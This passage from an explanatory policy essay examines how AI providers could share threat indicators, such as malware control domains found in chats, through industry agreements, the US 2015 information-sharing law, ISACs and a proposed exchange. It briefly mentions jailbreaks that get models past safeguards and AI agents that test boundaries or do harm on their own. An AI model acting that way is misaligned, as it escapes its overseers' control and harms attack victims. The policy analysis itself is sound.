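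The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by its six member companies, has the most developed information-sharing agreement among AI providers. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged details of security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). In February 2026 the group was planning to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership.

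The hospital attacker's control domain doesn't fit this agreement well. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or to manipulate them, but the man is attacking a hospital. If he used a jailbreak to get help with his malware, members could clearly share the jailbreak, but it is less clear that they could share the domain. The agreement also allows recipients to use shared information in only nine ways, such as improving safeguards and detecting misuse, and these don't include warning an outside victim.

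Several of the other plans also focus on protecting AI systems. A playbook from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) explains how companies can voluntarily tell the American government about incidents and flaws associated with AI systems. SAFE is mainly a response to AI agents that do harm by themselves. Its draft principles include confidential reports and "timely notification" of affected organisations, according to Muncaster (2026) in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. One security executive he quotes expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails. The same argument applies to human attackers whom a provider bans early, since those cases rarely appear in public reports either.

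The AI-ISAC would be closer to what the hospital needs. An ISAC is a centre through which companies, usually from one industry, exchange warnings. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC and assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 a CISA official described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)).

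Some in the industry doubt that a new centre is necessary. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, argues for using the existing ones in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, agrees. He told a House subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions, and that many AI developers already have voluntary channels to the government (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The argument is convincing when a provider knows the victim's industry. A hospital, for example, probably already gets warnings from the health industry's centre. But a provider can't tell from the control domain alone whether the victim is a hospital, a bank or a school. It would have to send the domain to every centre, so a single place to send it would save time.

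In Britain, the Early Warning service could handle the last step. Organisations register their internet addresses and domains for free, and the service alerts them when its sources suggest that someone is attacking their network. If a security company saw a computer at a registered address contacting the control domain, the service could alert the owner. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive requires each country to have a response team for cyber incidents and to let organisations exchange indicators voluntarily. A control domain found in a chat is just as useful to these systems as one found on an infected computer, though neither system was built for chatbots.

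### What the 2015 Act protects

The provider's lawyers in the example spent a day deciding whether to release the domain. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to make that decision easier. It lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" with other companies or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", according to Justia's copy of the Act. Before sharing, the company must remove personal details not directly tied to the threat, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 6, §1503*. If the company followed the Act, courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing, according to the text on the government website GovInfo.

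Sharing remains voluntary under the Act, which also reduces the risk that a company's warning will be used against it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists restrictions on how regulators may use shared information and on its release under freedom of information law.

No court appears to have decided whether the Act covers information drawn from chats. The Act uses the definition of "cyber threat indicator" in section 650 of the same title of the U.S. Code, according to the text on GovInfo. That definition depends on what the information describes, regardless of where the company found it. It includes information needed to identify malicious command and control, so the hospital attacker's domain seems to qualify. A phishing email that the model helped to write may qualify too, because the definition also includes methods of tricking users into letting an attacker in.

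Most of the conversation would not qualify, because the man's name, his reasons for the attack and his questions about other subjects are not needed to identify the control server. A threat to shoot somebody is not a cybersecurity threat, so the Act does not cover the referrals to police described earlier. It also does not override European privacy law.

### Rivals that share data

Competition law limits what rival AI providers may agree among themselves. The Act exempts private companies that exchange indicators, or help each other against a cyber threat, for cybersecurity purposes. According to the bill's text in the Cyber Policy Portal, the exemption covers only exchanges and help meant to prevent, investigate or mitigate threats to information systems, or to pass on indicators for that purpose.

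The exception doesn't allow boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. This limit matters little when companies share a control domain, which has no obvious commercial value. It matters more if the six largest providers share the names of banned users and all agree not to serve them. A wrongly banned security tester could then argue that the companies had boycotted her. Sharing the names would be easier to defend if each company checked the evidence and made its own decision.

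Meserole asked the government for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition law and export controls. The Frontier Model Forum had to develop its own legal arrangements before its members could start sharing information, which suggests that the Act did not remove all their doubts. This may be partly because members also share information about what their models can do, much of which probably does not count as a cyber threat indicator.

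### A law that keeps expiring

The Act was originally valid for ten years and expired on 30 September 2025. During the government shutdown that followed, companies had no legal protection under it for six weeks, until 12 November, when Congress extended it to the end of January (McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed an extension on 3 February 2026, which ran to 30 September and applied retroactively to the gap (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A temporary spending law later moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

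The Act is therefore in force as of 5 December 2026 but expires in six days. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress had not passed the next spending law as of 30 November. One senator expected a temporary measure lasting until February or March. That measure could also extend the Act, but companies would again have only a few months of certainty.

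Thirty-five business groups want Congress to renew the Act for ten years in the annual defence bill. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that only the House version of the bill does this. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long renewal only if it comes with limits on the agency CISA, whose past work he considers a threat to free speech. The Trump administration wants a simple extension. Experts consulted by government auditors also favour long-term renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

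A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal, but it removes the promised protection from lawsuits. In *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, the law firm Morrison Foerster thought the added risk was greatest for sharing among private companies. These lawyers' predictions don't show how much sharing fell. Still, a provider that has to recheck the law every few months has a reason to keep its approval step slow. The retroactive extension protected companies that kept sharing during the gap, but they could not have known it would come.

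In July 2026 CISA set up a group of councils called ANCHOR-CI to widen information sharing with companies that run critical infrastructure (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). But the group's charter leaves out the liability protection that members of an earlier council had. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, its security chief, Errol Weiss, says companies relied on that protection to talk openly about their weaknesses.

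### Why a chat is harder to share than a file

VirusTotal avoids most of these decisions because sharing is part of the service. Security companies can search the uploaded files, so an investigator who doesn't know the uploader can notice something that everyone else missed. ESET found PromptLock this way, and Dixon could follow Comment Crew there as an outsider.

Only one provider sees a chat, so if its software and staff miss the control domain in it, no outsider can find it there. If they notice it, the provider still has to decide whether to tell anyone.

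Providers could pool only the domains, file fingerprints and internet addresses found in the accounts they ban for cyberattacks. Security companies could search the pool and compare it with what they see on customers' networks. Unlike copying VirusTotal, this would not expose millions of private conversations. The pool would be much smaller than VirusTotal's collection and would miss attackers whom no provider had banned, but it would remove the need for a separate decision about each domain.

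Giving many companies access doesn't guarantee that one of them will look. Files from famous spying operations sat unrecognised on the Anubis sandbox for months. An attacker can also search a public pool for his own domain, so providers would have to restrict access. That would also keep out some independent researchers like Dixon.

### The proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes that governments set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. Model providers, cloud companies and others whose systems AI agents run on would share signs of attacks by those agents with the exchange, which would look for connections between them. The proposal follows the example of the Global Signal Exchange, which Google set up in 2024 with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation to share signs of online fraud.

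Combining sources could reveal attacks that no single company would recognise. In the hospital example, the provider may have only a domain in some faulty code. The cloud company hosting the server at that domain may see computers at a hospital and two clinics connecting to it every ten minutes, which could be ordinary software checking for updates. If both companies send the domain to the exchange, its staff can see that a program someone was debugging in a suspicious chat is now running at three medical organisations, and they can warn all three.

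The match works because both records contain the same domain. A second AI provider may have seen the man ask how to sort stolen patient records, but if he didn't mention the domain, the exchange can't easily connect that request with the others.

The essay gives the exchange a second purpose: to show governments how attackers use AI. Governments need this information to decide, for example, whether a model requires stronger safeguards, and companies may hold back or distort the evidence. Totals and descriptions of techniques would be enough for this. They would still be useful weeks later, but the hospital can't wait that long for a control domain. The exchange would therefore need a fast service for indicators and a slower one for research, with different staff and probably different rules.

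The essay does not say whether companies would have to take part. This is a serious gap, because its main complaint about providers is that they share findings only when it is in their interest.

### Four obstacles

A provider has reasons to keep quiet. Telling the hospital about the domain may also reveal that the provider's model helped repair the malware, and the hospital might sue or go to a newspaper. Forrester sees publicity as a partial remedy, because companies that publish misuse reports put pressure on competitors to do the same. That pressure works for reports that customers can see, but it does little for private notices, because nobody outside knows when a provider decides not to send one. Providers could publish how many victims they warned and how long it took, which would expose a company that never warned anyone.

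Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. Forrester complains that security companies often seem to give details only to customers and prospective customers who have signed one. The 2015 Act supports such restrictions by requiring a company that receives an indicator to follow the sender's lawful limits on sharing or using it. These limits make some companies more willing to share, but they can also keep recipients from passing a warning on. If a provider tells a competitor about the control domain but forbids it to share the domain, that does not help the hospital. It would be better to release the domain freely and restrict only the account of how investigators found it.

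Publication can also help attackers. A public list of file fingerprints would have shown GTG-20006 which of its malware to rebuild. A detailed account of how a provider recognises long chains of automated steps could help attackers avoid detection. Publishing a control domain reveals very little that other attackers can use, and the domain's owner usually discovers the block anyway when victims stop connecting. Providers can send the domain to security companies first and publish it a few days later, after those companies' products have begun to block it, but small organisations that rely on public lists would then be among the last to receive it.

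The opposite problem is too much information. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague sharing rules can overwhelm recipients with reports that lack context, while the people who most need a report never get it because nobody has made them responsible for receiving it. Meserole names water, energy, healthcare and local government as areas where small operators have weak defences. Suppose a hospital with three IT workers gets a list of 5,000 new malicious domains a day. The staff can't review them all, but a firewall can block every domain on the list and alert staff only when a hospital computer tries to contact one. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the firewall also blocks 50 more harmless domains each day, so the list's accuracy still matters.

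A personal warning should be much rarer. If the provider knows that an attacker is targeting this hospital, one of its investigators should call a named person there instead of adding a line to the list.

### A duty to share

A law requiring providers to pass on what they find would reduce some of these obstacles. Providers could no longer keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they would need less legal discussion before sharing. Companies that warn victims would not look worse than companies that say nothing. Fixed deadlines would also produce dates that providers' reports now lack, such as when they confirmed an attack and when they told the victim.

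The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. An incident generally counts as serious only after it has led to harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so these reports come too late for early warning. They also go to a regulator rather than to the organizations that might be attacked next.

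The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports. It warns that broad duties would produce so many reports that the important ones get lost, and that short deadlines could force companies to report before they understand what happened. If telling another company about a threat also triggered a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would share less. Authorities may also lack the staff to act on the reports. The companies that fund the forum would be subject to such a duty, so there is reason to check its arguments carefully, but banks and police forces face similar problems with reports of suspicious activity.

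The effect of a legal duty to report depends heavily on what triggers it. In a hypothetical example, a provider's software flags 2,000 suspicious cyber requests a month, and investigators confirm 20 control domains among them. If the law required a report of every suspicion, 99% of the reports would contain no confirmed domain. If it required reports only after confirmation, the provider would file 20 useful reports, but it could avoid the duty by leaving flagged chats unread. The law would therefore need a deadline for reviewing the most serious flags.

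A narrow version would require the provider to send each confirmed control domain to a shared list within a day, and to notify the victim directly if it knows who that is. It would not require the provider to disclose the user's name or the conversation. Attackers would have another reason to move to open-weight models, but probably a weak one, since providers already ban the accounts they catch. The main risk is that a provider facing a fine for every late report would be tempted to confirm domains on too little evidence. The law should therefore protect honest mistakes only if the provider corrects them promptly.
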